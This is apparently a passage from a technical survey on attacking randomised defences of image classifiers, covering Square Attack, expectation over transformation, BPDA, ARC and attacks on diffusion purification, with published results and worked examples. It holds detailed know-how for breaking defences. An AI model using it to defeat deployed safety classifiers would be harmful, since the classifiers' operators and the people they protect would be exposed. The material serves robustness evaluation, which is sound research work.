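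On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, Square Attack succeeded on every image within 10,000 queries (ε = 0.05). Adding noise to the input lowered the success rate to between 79% and 90%, depending on the amount of noise. Adding noise to a hidden layer lowered it to 71%, and adding noise to the output scores lowered it to 66%. Random scaling lowered it to 60% with a narrow range and 43% with a wide one. In another test with the wide range, the success rate was 44.5% whether the limit was 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 queries, which is consistent with the search getting stuck on a low reading.

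Dashtbani and colleagues then gave Square Attack the averaging reply, on the same network:

| Defence | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 25 | k = 50 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input noise (smaller amount) | 56.8% | 82.7% | 97.0% | 92.8% | 83.7% |
| Output noise | 56.5% | 69.9% | 87.2% | 88.9% | 84.4% |
| Hidden-layer noise | 58.9% | 71.6% | 84.9% | 86.6% | 83.9% |
| Random scaling, 0.5 to 10 | 40.5% | 55.5% | 62.5% | 72.2% | 74.1% |
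| Random scaling, 0.5 to 1,000 | 36.3% | 42.5% | 75.7% | 70.1% | 73.2% |

The first two columns allow 1,000 candidates per image, so k = 10 takes up to 10,000 queries. The other three come from a separate test with half as many images and, by the paper's general rule, a limit of 10,000 queries. Comparisons between the two groups are therefore rough, and the jump from 42.5% to 75.7% in the last row may be partly due to the change of test. The noise defences show the predicted trade-off, with success peaking at 25 or 50 queries per candidate and then falling as the attack runs out of candidates.

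Random scaling held up best, but an attacker with 10,000 queries still succeeded on nearly three-quarters of the images. The attacker may not need to average out the randomness, because a factor common to all the scores cancels out of AutoAttack's scaled margin loss. For example, scores of 8, 6 and 3 give (8 − 6)/(8 − 3) = 0.4, and so do scores of 80, 60 and 30. Under the paper's threat model the attacker sees the scaled scores, so this loss should remove the randomness from every query. This follows from the algebra, but an experiment would still have to confirm it.

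When the attacker has the weights, random search with averaged queries can also be a weaker test of a randomised defence than a gradient attack. Croce and Hein ran Square Attack on one such defence with 20 queries per decision and 1,000 candidates, and accuracy fell only from 82.39% to 78.61%. Auto-PGD with averaged gradients lowered it to 48.81%.

### Misleading answers without noise

Averaging repeated queries has no effect on a defence that always gives the same answer to the same image. In 2022 Chen and colleagues proposed such a defence, Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), which keeps the winning label but reshapes its reported lead over the runner-up into a wave. On parts of the wave, the reported lead grows as the image gets closer to being misclassified, so the search rejects useful changes and gets stuck in a trough.

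Two groups published nearly the same attack on AAA in 2026. It alternates between minimising and maximising the reported lead, switching when several candidates in a row bring no progress. Dashtbani and colleagues call this the Pendulum attack. On CIFAR-10 it raised Square Attack's success rate against AAA from 45.8% to 81.4%, but successful runs took an average of 2,946 queries instead of 115. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) found in *Dashed Line Defense* that changing direction lowered an ImageNet model's accuracy under attack from 61.7% to 41.5%. Their defence breaks the wave into short, disconnected pieces. A better candidate gets a lower reading on some pieces and a higher one on others, so the attacker cannot tell whether a lower or a higher reading means progress.

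A defence called gradient confusion is designed to create a more persistent bias. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, compute how the scores change with the image, then adjust the reported probabilities so that the apparent gradient points as far as possible from the true one. The winning label stays the same, and inference takes about 15% longer. For very small random steps, they prove that the chance of a wrong decision is at least the angle between the two gradients divided by 180 degrees. In a trace of ten CIFAR-10 images, the average angle stayed at 25 to 28 degrees, which guarantees only about 15% wrong decisions. The guarantee also weakens as the steps grow, and Square Attack takes large steps, so the theory explains only part of the measured effect.

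The defences greatly reduced Square Attack's success rate when it was limited to 1,000 queries. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded on 99.4% of images without a defence, 47.3% with random scaling, 43.4% with AAA and 30.7% with gradient confusion. On an ImageNet transformer, it succeeded less often against AAA (26.7%) than against gradient confusion (33.8%).

Javeri and colleagues also tested two adaptive attacks on the transformer, one that averages ten queries per candidate and the Pendulum attack, and reported the higher success rate for each defence. These rates were 40.5% for AAA, 36.2% for random scaling and 30.1% for gradient confusion. But ordinary Square Attack had already succeeded on 33.8% of images against gradient confusion, so the worst-case rate for that defence is at least that high, and its lead over random scaling is at most 2.4 points. Averaging wastes nine of every ten queries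 when a defence returns identical answers. Against random scaling, ten queries per candidate leave only 100 candidates within the query limit, far fewer than in the tests by Dashtbani and colleagues.

Random scaling, the dashed-line defence and gradient confusion all return the same label as the undefended model for every image, so they have the same adversarial examples. An attacker with the weights can find these by running PGD on the undefended model, and an attacker who uses only the labels can find them too. Fu et al. and Dashtbani et al. both acknowledge that their defences do nothing against such label-only attacks. Dashtbani et al. reply that these attacks typically take thousands of queries where score-based ones take dozens, so the defence still increases the number of queries needed for each adversarial example.

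## How does an attack handle a defence that is itself random?

Even a white-box attacker facing a randomised defence needs a change to the image that works on random draws the attack has never seen. The standard method is to average the gradient over many draws, although ordinary PGD does almost as well against several well-known defences.

### Why one gradient can mislead

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, proposed a defence for ImageNet classifiers that needs no retraining. It resizes each 299 × 299 image to a random size of up to 330 pixels, then places it at a random position in a 331 × 331 frame padded with zeros. This gives 12,528 possible patterns. On images that the networks had classified correctly, the random patterns lowered accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points.

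They tested it with the Carlini–Wagner attack on an Inception v3 network. When they computed the attack on one fixed pattern, accuracy on that pattern fell to 1.1%, but under fresh random patterns it was 97.4%, as high as on unchanged images. Attacking 21 fixed patterns at once lowered accuracy to 0.6% on those patterns and 62.9% on fresh ones. Even tiny differences between patterns made the attack less effective. In a test with only four patterns, each shifted by one pixel, an attack that almost always succeeded on three of them left 70.2% accuracy on the fourth.

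Xie and colleagues concluded that iterative attacks overfit to the patterns they are computed on. The choice of attack probably also made the examples less effective on fresh patterns. The Carlini–Wagner attack minimises the change to the image, so its examples lie only just beyond the decision boundary, and a slight shift can move them back across it. FGSM with a budget of 10/255 takes one large step instead. When Xie and colleagues computed it on the same 21 patterns, accuracy on fresh patterns was only 32.8%.

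Gradients from different draws can also disagree about which way to move a pixel. Suppose a defence picks one of four transformations with equal probability, and the gradients for three pixel values are as follows:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformation 1 | +3 | −2 | +1 |
| Transformation 2 | +2 | +4 | −9 |
| Transformation 3 | +4 | −3 | +2 |
| Transformation 4 | +1 | +5 | +1 |
| Average | +2.5 | +1 | −1.25 |

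An attacker who saw only transformation 1 would raise A, lower B and raise C. To raise the average loss, the attacker should raise A and B and lower C, so the gradient from transformation 1 alone has the wrong sign for B and C.

### Averaging over the draws

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) introduced expectation over transformation (EOT) in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* to make adversarial examples that survive changes of camera angle, lighting and distance, rather than to attack random defences. For each of 1,000 ImageNet images, they optimised an adversarial perturbation over random rotations, rescalings, shifts, brightness changes and noise. They then tested each image under 1,000 new random transformations, and the classifier gave the attacker's chosen label 96.4% of the time on average. They also 3D-printed a turtle with an adversarial pattern on its shell, and the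 classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs.

The same method works when the defender makes the random changes. Let t_θ be the transformation that the defence applies when it draws the random numbers θ, and let L_θ(x) be the loss on image x after that transformation. The attacker tries to maximise the average loss, E[L_θ(x)]. If each θ has probability p_θ, the gradient of that average is

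∇E[L_θ(x)] = ∇ Σ p_θ L_θ(x) = Σ p_θ ∇L_θ(x) = E[∇L_θ(x)]

The middle step uses only the rule that the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives. For continuous randomness, such as Gaussian noise, an integral replaces the sum and the result holds under mild conditions. The gradient of the expected loss is therefore the expected gradient, which the attacker can estimate by sampling. With m samples, the PGD update becomes

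xⁱ⁺¹ = Π( xⁱ + α · sign( (1/m) Σⱼ ∇L(f(t_θⱼ(xⁱ)), y) ) )

At each step, the attacker

1. draws m fresh sets of random numbers, θ₁ to θₘ,
2. runs the defended classifier f on the current image once with each set and computes the m gradients,
3. averages them, and
4. takes an ordinary PGD step with the average.

With m = 1 this is ordinary PGD on the randomised model. A run of k steps takes k × m gradient computations.

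The number of samples needed depends on how much the gradients disagree. *DIGN* (2026) compares the gradients from 32 noise draws for each of 100 CIFAR-10 images. In a model that only adds Gaussian noise, the average absolute cosine similarity between two gradients for the same image was 0.43. If the typical similarity is c and the errors are independent and equally large, the average of m gradients has a cosine similarity to the true average of about

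√( mc / (1 + (m − 1)c) )

For c = 0.43, this value is 0.66 with one sample, 0.94 with ten and 0.97 with twenty. The defence proposed in *DIGN* deliberately makes gradients diverge, which lowers c to about 0.02, so ten samples would reach only 0.41.

EOT maximises the average loss, not the chance of a wrong label, so even a perfect average gradient can still produce an attack that usually fails. If an attack raises the loss by 20 on one in ten of the defence's random draws and doesn't change it on the rest, the average rises by 2, but the defence still classifies the image correctly nine times out of ten. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) makes a related objection, treating EOT as a transfer attack because the attacker optimises against an average of many models while the defence answers with a single one.

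### The attacks of 2018

Xie and colleagues had dismissed an attack on all 12,528 patterns as "computationally impossible", but an attacker can sample patterns at each step instead of trying them all. Athalye and colleagues did this with EOT in their 2018 study of gradient masking, drawing 30 new patterns at each of 1,000 steps. Their attack reduced accuracy to 0.0% with a budget of 0.031. The defenders' strongest attack had left accuracy at 32.8% with a larger budget of 10/255 (0.039). The EOT attack also produced its chosen label for every image, even when success required an error on all ten draws.

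Sampling new patterns at every step also addresses the overfitting. A change to the image that works on 21 fixed patterns may exploit their peculiarities, but with new patterns each time, only a change that works on most of them keeps raising the loss.

In the same study, Athalye and colleagues broke stochastic activation pruning, a defence by Dhillon and colleagues that randomly sets some neurons in each layer to zero and scales up the rest to compensate. Dhillon and colleagues had tested it only with attacks that take a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues used an iterative attack, averaged ten gradients at each step, and fixed a numerical problem that made the gradients explode. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 9% at ε = 0.015 and to 0% at ε = 0.031. At ε = 0.031, it stayed below 10% even when an image counted as an error only if the network got it wrong ten times out of ten.

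Strictly speaking, the derivation of EOT does not cover this defence. A neuron's chance of surviving depends on its activation, and therefore on the image, so the probabilities p_θ change as the attack changes the pixels. Averaging gradients as if the probabilities were fixed omits this effect. The attack's success suggests that the effect was unimportant here.

### Defences that are random and also block the gradient

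EOT needs a gradient for every draw, but some random transformations don't have a useful one. Athalye and colleagues solved this problem with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Computing a gradient takes a forward pass, which runs the model on the image, and a backward pass, which applies the chain rule from the loss back to the pixels. BPDA leaves the forward pass unchanged, but on the backward pass it replaces the operation that lacks a useful gradient with a differentiable approximation.

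In the simplest case, the defence applies a transformation g that returns something close to the original image, as a denoiser or a rounding step does. Because g(x) ≈ x, the attacker can treat its derivative as 1:

∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x)

The attacker transforms the image, computes the gradient with respect to the transformed version and applies that gradient to the original.

Suppose a defence rounds pixel values to the nearest multiple of 32, so 140 becomes 128. The true gradient of the rounding at 140 is zero. With BPDA, the attacker runs the classifier on 128, finds that the loss would rise if this value were higher, and raises the original pixel by 2. After three such steps the pixel is 146, which is within a budget of 8 but now rounds to 160, so the classifier's input has changed by 32.

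The stand-in must replace the defence only on the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used it on the forward pass too, the attack was "completely ineffective" against one defence and many times weaker against another, presumably because it was optimising against a different model from the one under attack. BPDA gradients are approximate, so the attack often needs more steps.

BPDA also works on defences without randomness. Thermometer encoding turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A CIFAR-10 model with this encoding kept 50% accuracy under the defenders' own attack at ε = 0.031. Athalye and colleagues replaced the encoding's jumps with ramps on the backward pass and reduced accuracy to 1% at half that budget. BPDA also reduced PixelDefend's accuracy from the claimed 46% to 9%, about the same as the 10% that SPSA reached without gradients.

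For a transformation that is both random and non-differentiable, the attacker uses the two methods together. The attacker draws m transformations, computes the gradient at each transformed image with BPDA, and averages the results. Guo and colleagues had proposed five transformations as defences for ImageNet classifiers, which needed different treatments:

| Transformation | Random | Blocks the gradient | Attack |
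|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping and rescaling | yes | no | EOT |
| Reducing the number of colour levels | no | yes | BPDA |
| JPEG compression | no | yes | BPDA |
| Dropping random pixels and filling them in smoothly | yes | yes | EOT and BPDA |
| Rebuilding the image from patches of clean images | yes | yes | EOT and BPDA |

The strongest of these defences kept over 60% accuracy in tests by Guo and colleagues, who believed that hiding the random numbers was "particularly crucial". Athalye and colleagues reduced that defence's accuracy to 0% at the smallest budget Guo's team had considered, and made the classifier output their chosen label every time.

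*Stochastic Security* (2020) describes the combination of BPDA and EOT as the strongest known attack on defences that transform the image first. Researchers still use it, now mostly against diffusion-based purification. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) gives an algorithm that follows the steps above, and *TARO* (2026) uses a similar attack with 20 steps of 20 samples, or 400 gradient computations per image. An attacker who knows the random numbers in advance doesn't need to average. In one test, *PurSAMERE* (2026) makes the defence deterministic by fixing the random seed for both the defence and the attack, and uses BPDA alone.

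### What the randomness costs the attacker

Randomness can slow these attacks without stopping them. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (Sharad, Truong and colleagues, 2018) tested three randomised defences on 100 ImageNet images, using EOT, BPDA or both to attack them. Without randomness, the attacks needed fewer than 20 steps to make the network assign a probability of 0.8 to the chosen label. With randomness, they needed between 20 and 140 steps to reach even 0.6. The attacks were slowest against a defence that adds uniform noise of up to 0.2 (on a scale from 0 to 1) to every pixel value and then reduces the number of colour levels.

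Making an attack take more steps gives little protection, since the attacker can usually wait. Athalye and colleagues argue that slowing an attack from one second to ten does not make a defence more robust. The size of the change an attack must make to the image matters more. Sharad and colleagues found that high-confidence adversarial examples needed a normalised Euclidean change of less than 0.02 without randomness and more than 0.035 with the strongest noise. That noise could therefore protect against an attacker limited to a change between those values. In 2017, EOT's inventors likewise found that a wider range of transformations generally required a larger change to the image.

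The extra protection lowers accuracy on ordinary images. With noise of up to 0.1, half the strongest level, the defence that reduces colour levels already lost six or seven points.

### Breaking the same defences without averaging

EOT's successes in 2018 made it a standard part of such evaluations. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), by Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, advises evaluators to average the gradient over n queries instead of averaging the results of n failed attacks, because an iterative attack needs a stable gradient. But they found they had not needed EOT to break one of the randomised defences in the study.

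In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (2022), Gao, Shumailov and colleagues tested how often an attack needs to average gradients over several random samples of the defence. They first built a simple defence that rotates each image by a random angle between −90 and 90 degrees. They attacked it on 1,000 ImageNet images, with ε = 8/255 and 50 gradient computations per image. PGD with ten steps and five samples per step succeeded on 100% of images when any wrong label counted, and on 99.0% when the attack had to produce a chosen label. PGD with 50 steps and one sample per step had the same success rates.

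They then took the published code for five earlier attacks, set the number of samples to one and adjusted the number and size of the steps:

| Defence | Steps × samples, published attack | Success | Steps with one sample | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random crops | 1,000 × 30 | 100% | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 1,000 × 30 | 100% | 200 | 100% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | 500 × 10 | 100% | 500 | 100% |
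| k-winners | 100 × 1,000 | 100% | 40,000 | 98.4% |
| Noise-based detector | 100 × 40 | 100% | 4,000 | 96.1% |

An attack that used only 200 patterns, one at a time, broke random resizing and padding, although the defenders' attack on 21 fixed patterns had largely failed. More surprisingly, the attack without averaging also broke the random-crop defence, which takes a vote over 30 small crops, each covering about 9% of the image. The attack used only one crop per step, and it needed a learning rate of 0.001 instead of 0.1. The attacks on the k-winners model and the detector also used smaller steps, while those on the other two defences kept their original step size.

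The appendix to *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* explains that two of the five defences are not randomised classifiers. The k-winners model is deterministic, and the published attack smoothed its erratic gradients by averaging over noise that the attacker added to the image. The other is a test that flags adversarial examples by their behaviour under noise. The evidence on randomised classifiers therefore comes from the remaining three defences and the rotation test.

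The table also doesn't measure how many gradients EOT wastes. The published attacks were designed to succeed, not to use as few gradients as possible, and EOT might have worked with far fewer than 30,000. The methods tied in the rotation test, which gave them equal compute.

### Why many noisy steps can replace an average

Gao and colleagues attribute these results to implicit averaging across steps. In ordinary PGD, the defence also makes a new random draw at every step. If the steps are small, the image hardly moves between them, so a run of 50 steps adds up 50 noisy directions computed at nearly the same point. The errors tend to cancel, and the direction common to all the steps accumulates.

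In an invented example, one pixel value starts at its original value, with ε = 8/255. Its average gradient is positive and constant, but each draw has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation five times the average. If PGD followed the average gradient, it would move the value up to the edge of the box and keep it there. With the noise, it moves the value the wrong way at some steps, and even after a long run the value hovers below the edge.

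| Samples per step | Step size | Wrong moves | Gradient computations to reach the edge, at average speed | Average distance from the edge later on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/255 | 42% | 25 | 4.2/255 |
| 1 | 0.5/255 | 42% | 101 | 1.3/255 |
| 10 | 2/255 | 26% | 85 | 1.1/255 |

The attacker can reduce the noise by averaging several gradients before each step or by taking smaller steps. With steps of 2/255 and one gradient sample per step, the perturbation leaves about half of its budget unused. Cutting the step size to a quarter fixes most of this and takes about as much total computation as averaging ten samples.

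The experiments show the same trade-off between samples and step size. In tests on classifiers with added Gaussian noise, PGD without averaging worked better with small steps, and EOT with larger ones. On the k-winners model, an attack with small steps and no averaging lowered accuracy almost exactly as fast per gradient computation as one with large steps and averaging.

### When explicit averaging pays

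The tie no longer holds when the defence is random enough. Gao and colleagues tested this with randomised smoothing, which adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image and takes a majority vote on the label. It is usually used to prove that no change below a certain size can alter the label, but they used it as a defence with adjustable randomness. They attacked ImageNet models with ε = 8/255 and a chosen target label, and tried several step sizes for each combination of steps and samples.

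With a noise standard deviation of 0.25 (on a scale from 0 to 1), PGD without averaging did well if it ran for enough steps. At 0.5, averaging always did better for the same number of gradient computations. With 1,000 computations per image, 100 steps of ten samples succeeded on 40.3% of images, and 1,000 steps of one sample succeeded on 34.8%. Noise at that level is about 16 times the largest perturbation the attacker is allowed. Classifiers must be trained on noisy images to cope with it, and this training weakens the protection. On a milder defence that injected several kinds of noise, ten steps of ten samples and 100 steps of one sample both succeeded on close to 100% of images.

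The sign operation in PGD may explain the gap. EOT averages the gradients and then takes the sign, while ordinary PGD takes the sign of every gradient separately. Its steps therefore add up to a majority vote, which can disagree with the average. In the table of four transformations, three of the four gradients for value C are positive, but the average is negative because the fourth is large and negative. PGD with one sample per step raises C three times out of four, and smaller steps will not correct that. With ten samples per step, the attack lowers C about three times out of four. Such cases should be more common when draws differ greatly, although Gao and colleagues did not test this explanation.

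They found that attacks with a chosen target label benefit more from averaging than untargeted ones. A targeted attack has to produce one particular label on most draws, so it probably tolerates less error in direction.

Results on other defences also vary with the amount of randomness. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) reports that EOT was no stronger than ordinary PGD against its own randomised defence. In *DRIFT* (2025), by contrast, raising the number of samples from 5 to 20 lowered a randomised defence's accuracy by 5.82 points at ε = 1/255 and by about 19 points at budgets from 4/255 to 8/255. At 8/255, going from 10 to 20 samples lowered it by 6.34 points, so 20 may still have been too few. But the number of steps stayed the same, so the 20-sample attack computed four times as many gradients as the 5-sample attack. Using more steps with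 fewer samples might have achieved some of the same gain.

Hardware can also determine whether extra samples or extra steps are the better choice. An attacker with enough memory can compute all the samples for one step in parallel, but the steps must run one after another, so EOT can finish much sooner than PGD with the same number of gradient computations. Without that memory, extra samples take as much time as extra steps. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* reports this problem for a transfer attack that uses a purification model as its surrogate. Increasing the number of samples from one to five made the attack substantially more successful, but increasing it to ten added little and took far longer because the extra samples could not run in parallel.

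Gao and colleagues recommend tuning a standard attack before trying a more elaborate one. For a randomised defence, that means running PGD with one sample, many steps and several small step sizes, then adding samples to see whether accuracy falls further. An evaluator who starts with EOT may break the defence without noticing that a much simpler attack would also have worked.

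## Why do some randomised defences resist gradient averaging?

EOT broke the randomised defences of 2018, but several later ones kept most of their accuracy under it. Other attacks eventually reduced the accuracy of nearly all of these much further, and the obstacle differed between defences. In some cases, the gradients varied too much for an average over a few samples to be useful. In others, the attack averaged correctly but optimised the wrong quantity, or the gradients were already faulty before averaging.

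### Many transformations at once

In 2019 Raff and colleagues proposed Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT), which applies a large random selection of image transformations in random order and with random strengths. The transformations include noise, blurring, colour changes, cropping and JPEG compression. The team reported robust accuracy 24 times that of adversarial training.

Some of these transformations have no useful gradient, so Raff and colleagues attacked the defence with BPDA. They trained small neural networks to imitate the transformations and took gradients through those networks. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, rebuilt BaRT on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and compared attacks that used different gradients. Every attack used PGD with EOT, 40 steps and a perturbation budget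 of 16/255. The table gives the defence's accuracy under each attack.

| Gradient | 26 transformations | 21 differentiable ones |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation networks | 52.32% | 65.28% |
| Derivative treated as 1 | 36.49% | 41.25% |
| Exact where it exists, imitation elsewhere | 25.24% | 26.06% |

The imitation networks worked less well than treating the transformations as if they left the image unchanged. Each output pixel of an imitation network depends only on input pixels within about 11 positions, but cropping a 224-pixel image can move a pixel much further. The networks had also been trained on unaltered images, but during an attack they received images already altered by other transformations.

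Much of BaRT's apparent robustness therefore came from poor gradients. To study randomness separately, Sitawarin and colleagues built a defence from 33 differentiable transformations and tuned their strengths and probabilities to make it as robust as they could. On Imagenette, the tuned defence kept 70.79% accuracy against ordinary EOT with exact gradients, but 6.34% against a new attack.

They explain the gap by the variance of the gradients. For a smooth, convex problem, the error after T noisy gradient steps is at most proportional to

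1/T + s/√T

where s measures how much the gradient varies between draws. When s is large, the second term dominates, and halving the error takes four times as many steps. A classifier's loss surface isn't convex, so this is only a guide, but in their measurements the attacks with less variable gradients were also the stronger ones. Their attack differs from ordinary EOT in three respects:

- Ordinary EOT computes a cross-entropy loss for each draw and averages the gradients. The new attack averages the class scores first, then maximises the highest wrong score minus the correct one. Under cross-entropy, a draw on which the network is confidently right contributes almost no gradient, so the average depends mostly on draws that the attack has already fooled.
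- In a residual network, each block adds its output to a copy of its input. The attack halves the part of the gradient that passes through the blocks, which gives more weight to the part that passes through the copies. This lowers the variance.
- Each step follows running totals of earlier gradient signs, known as momentum, so information from past draws carries over. The attack combines six totals that forget at different rates, because the best single rate varied from one defence to another.

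Accuracy fell to 23% with momentum and the ordinary loss, but only to 51% with the other two changes and no momentum. Momentum, which accumulates gradients over steps, and averaging scores before the loss are both forms of averaging, so the defence had resisted only an inefficient form of it. Even the improved attack needed more than 1,000 steps before its results levelled off.

On CIFAR-10 the same attack had a much smaller effect, lowering accuracy from 33.83% to 29.91%. The transformations provided some robustness there, but two adversarially trained networks without randomness kept 45.30% and 46.89% accuracy.

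### When the average loss is the wrong target

A randomised ensemble holds several networks and picks one at random to answer each query. Pinot and colleagues proposed one with two networks in 2020. An attacker who has the weights can compute the average gradient exactly, without sampling noise. But Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) proved in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* that PGD on the average loss can miss adversarial examples even when every network is a linear classifier.

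In an invented example, the attacker may move an image a Euclidean distance of up to 1, and only two perpendicular directions, a and b, matter. Classifier 1 gives a wrong label once the image moves more than 0.8 in direction a, and classifier 2 does so beyond 0.8 in direction b. The defence uses each classifier half the time.

| Move along a and b | Loss of classifier 1 | Loss of classifier 2 | Average loss | Wrong answers |
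|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0% |
| 0.71 and 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0% |
| 1 and 0 | 0.80 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 50% |

Averaged PGD finds the diagonal move, which has the highest average loss but fools neither classifier. With a budget below 0.8, no attack could succeed, and with a budget above 1.13, the diagonal move would fool both. Between these budgets, the attacker can fool either classifier but not both.

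Restarts don't solve this, because an attack that keeps the run with the highest average loss will keep the diagonal move. In Dbouk and Shanbhag's CIFAR-10 test, accuracy was 61.10% after a single run of averaged PGD from the original image and 62.95% with ten random restarts.

Their own attack, ARC, works on the classifiers one at a time:

1. Take the classifiers in order, starting with the one that the defence uses most.
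2. Treat the current classifier as linear near the image, and estimate the direction and distance to its nearest decision boundary.
3. Add enough of that direction to the perturbation to fool this classifier, then rescale the result to the permitted length.
4. Keep the new perturbation if the ensemble's expected accuracy has not risen.

For deep networks, ARC repeats this in many small steps. In the example, ARC first moves along a and fools classifier 1. No permitted move fools both classifiers, so the error rate stays at 50%, the highest possible.

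| Dataset and budget | One adversarially trained network, PGD | Ensemble, averaged PGD | Ensemble, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 45.66% | 61.10% | 40.71% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 22.29% | 33.37% | 17.45% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 24.33% | 35.92% | 19.54% |

The ensemble looked about 11 to 15 points more robust than the single network but was about five points less robust. It uses that same network for about 90% of queries. On CIFAR-10, an attacker who ignored the second network would therefore have left accuracy at no more than about 51%, even if the second network never made a mistake (0.9 × 45.66 + 10). Averaged PGD left it ten points higher than that. It probably spent much of its budget on the rarely used second network, which was trained only on adversarial examples for the first and so may have been easier to fool.

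### A combination rule that masks the gradient

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) added randomness to an ensemble made from the layers of one network. The defence shrinks a CIFAR image to several resolutions, down to 4 × 4 pixels. It adds noise, small random shifts and colour changes, then feeds all the versions to the network together. Small classifiers attached to several layers then score the labels.

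The CrossMax rule combines these scores. It subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, then subtracts each label's highest remaining score across the layers. In the released code, a label's final score is its third-highest value across the layers. This prevents one fooled layer from overriding the others, but it makes gradients unreliable because a small change to the image can alter which layer supplies the third-highest value.

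Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack, without adversarial training. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with its released code and plotted its loss surface, which was full of spikes. Fixing the random numbers made the surface much smoother but left a clear local minimum. They then attacked 100 test images per dataset with ε = 8/255, adding one measure at a time:

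| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Computed on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| With EOT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| With more samples, more steps and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The copy replaces CrossMax with a plain average of the layers' scores, and the perturbations computed on it transfer to the real defence. Removing CrossMax lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 21 points, while the first use of EOT lowered it by five. Averaging may have contributed more to the last row, where the attack used up to 100 samples per step. But an attacker who only averaged more gradients through CrossMax would still have left an important source of the masking in place.

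Zhang and colleagues first reported much lower accuracies for this attack, 4% and 1%. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) traced these to a bug. The attack ran in stages, and each stage measured the limit of 8/255 from the previous stage's output, so some perturbations reached 160/255. In their corrected version, Zhang and colleagues combined their best results with those of a separate attack and got 10.9% and 13.6%. The defence therefore keeps a little robustness, but far less than its inventors had claimed.

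### Diffusion purification

Diffusion purification relies on a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. The defence first mixes the image x with Gaussian noise n,

x_t = √a · x + √(1 − a) · n

where a lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much of the image remains. The diffusion model then removes the noise over many small steps, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. More noise drowns more of the adversarial change but also more of the picture. In one set of tests in *ADBM* (2024), increasing the number of noising steps from 100 to 150 raised robust accuracy from 42.16% to 49.02% and lowered accuracy on clean images from 92.38% to 87.89%.

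An exact attack has to apply the chain rule through every denoising step, each of which is a full pass through a large network. Storing all the intermediate values usually takes too much memory. When Nie and colleagues introduced the DiffPure defence in 2022, they used the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by numerically solving another equation and needs far less memory. In their tests, DiffPure kept 70.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, according to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*.

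Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, suspected that numerical errors were spoiling this gradient. They replaced the long denoising process with a shorter one that removes the same amount of noise in fewer steps, and computed gradients through that. They also tested GDMP, a purifier that uses the input image to guide the denoising. These are the CIFAR-10 accuracies at ε = 8/255:

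| Gradient | DiffPure | GDMP |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA | 81.45% | 75.59% |
| Adjoint method | 74.38% | – |
| Shortened process | 46.84% | 24.06% |

BPDA works poorly against diffusion purifiers because it treats a purifier's output as nearly equal to its input. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* finds this roughly true of blurring and JPEG compression, but diffusion purifiers change even clean images substantially. The choice of attack also mattered, as AutoAttack left DiffPure with 63.60% robust accuracy, almost 17 points more than PGD with EOT did.

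Other researchers computed the full gradient by storing only the image after each denoising step and recalculating the rest. *DiffAttack* (2023) worked through the process in segments and added a loss at intermediate steps. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) found faults in all earlier implementations of this approach. Some recalculated a step at a slightly different time setting because of rounding. For purifiers guided by the input, the implementations also left out the gradient through the guidance.

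MimicDiffusion, a purifier that generates a new image from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance, shows how much a missing gradient can affect measured robustness. The attack in the original paper had no meaningful gradient to follow, and the defended classifier kept 92.67% accuracy on CIFAR-10. When Kassis and colleagues restored the gradient, a majority vote over 128 purifications of each image was correct only 25.78% of the time.

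Results also depend on how an evaluator counts errors. Suppose an adversarial image fools the classifier on 10% of purifications. A test with one purification will probably record a correct answer. Ten purifications have a 65% chance of including at least one error, but the majority of the ten will almost always be right. Kassis and colleagues used both of the stricter counts on 256 CIFAR-10 images:

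| Gradient | DiffPure, no error allowed | DiffPure, majority vote | GDMP, no error allowed | GDMP, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPDA | 32.81% | 72.27% | 27.73% | 53.52% |
| Full, earlier code | 36.91% | – | 31.05% | – |
| Full, corrected code | 17.19% | 39.45% | 7.03% | 16.80% |

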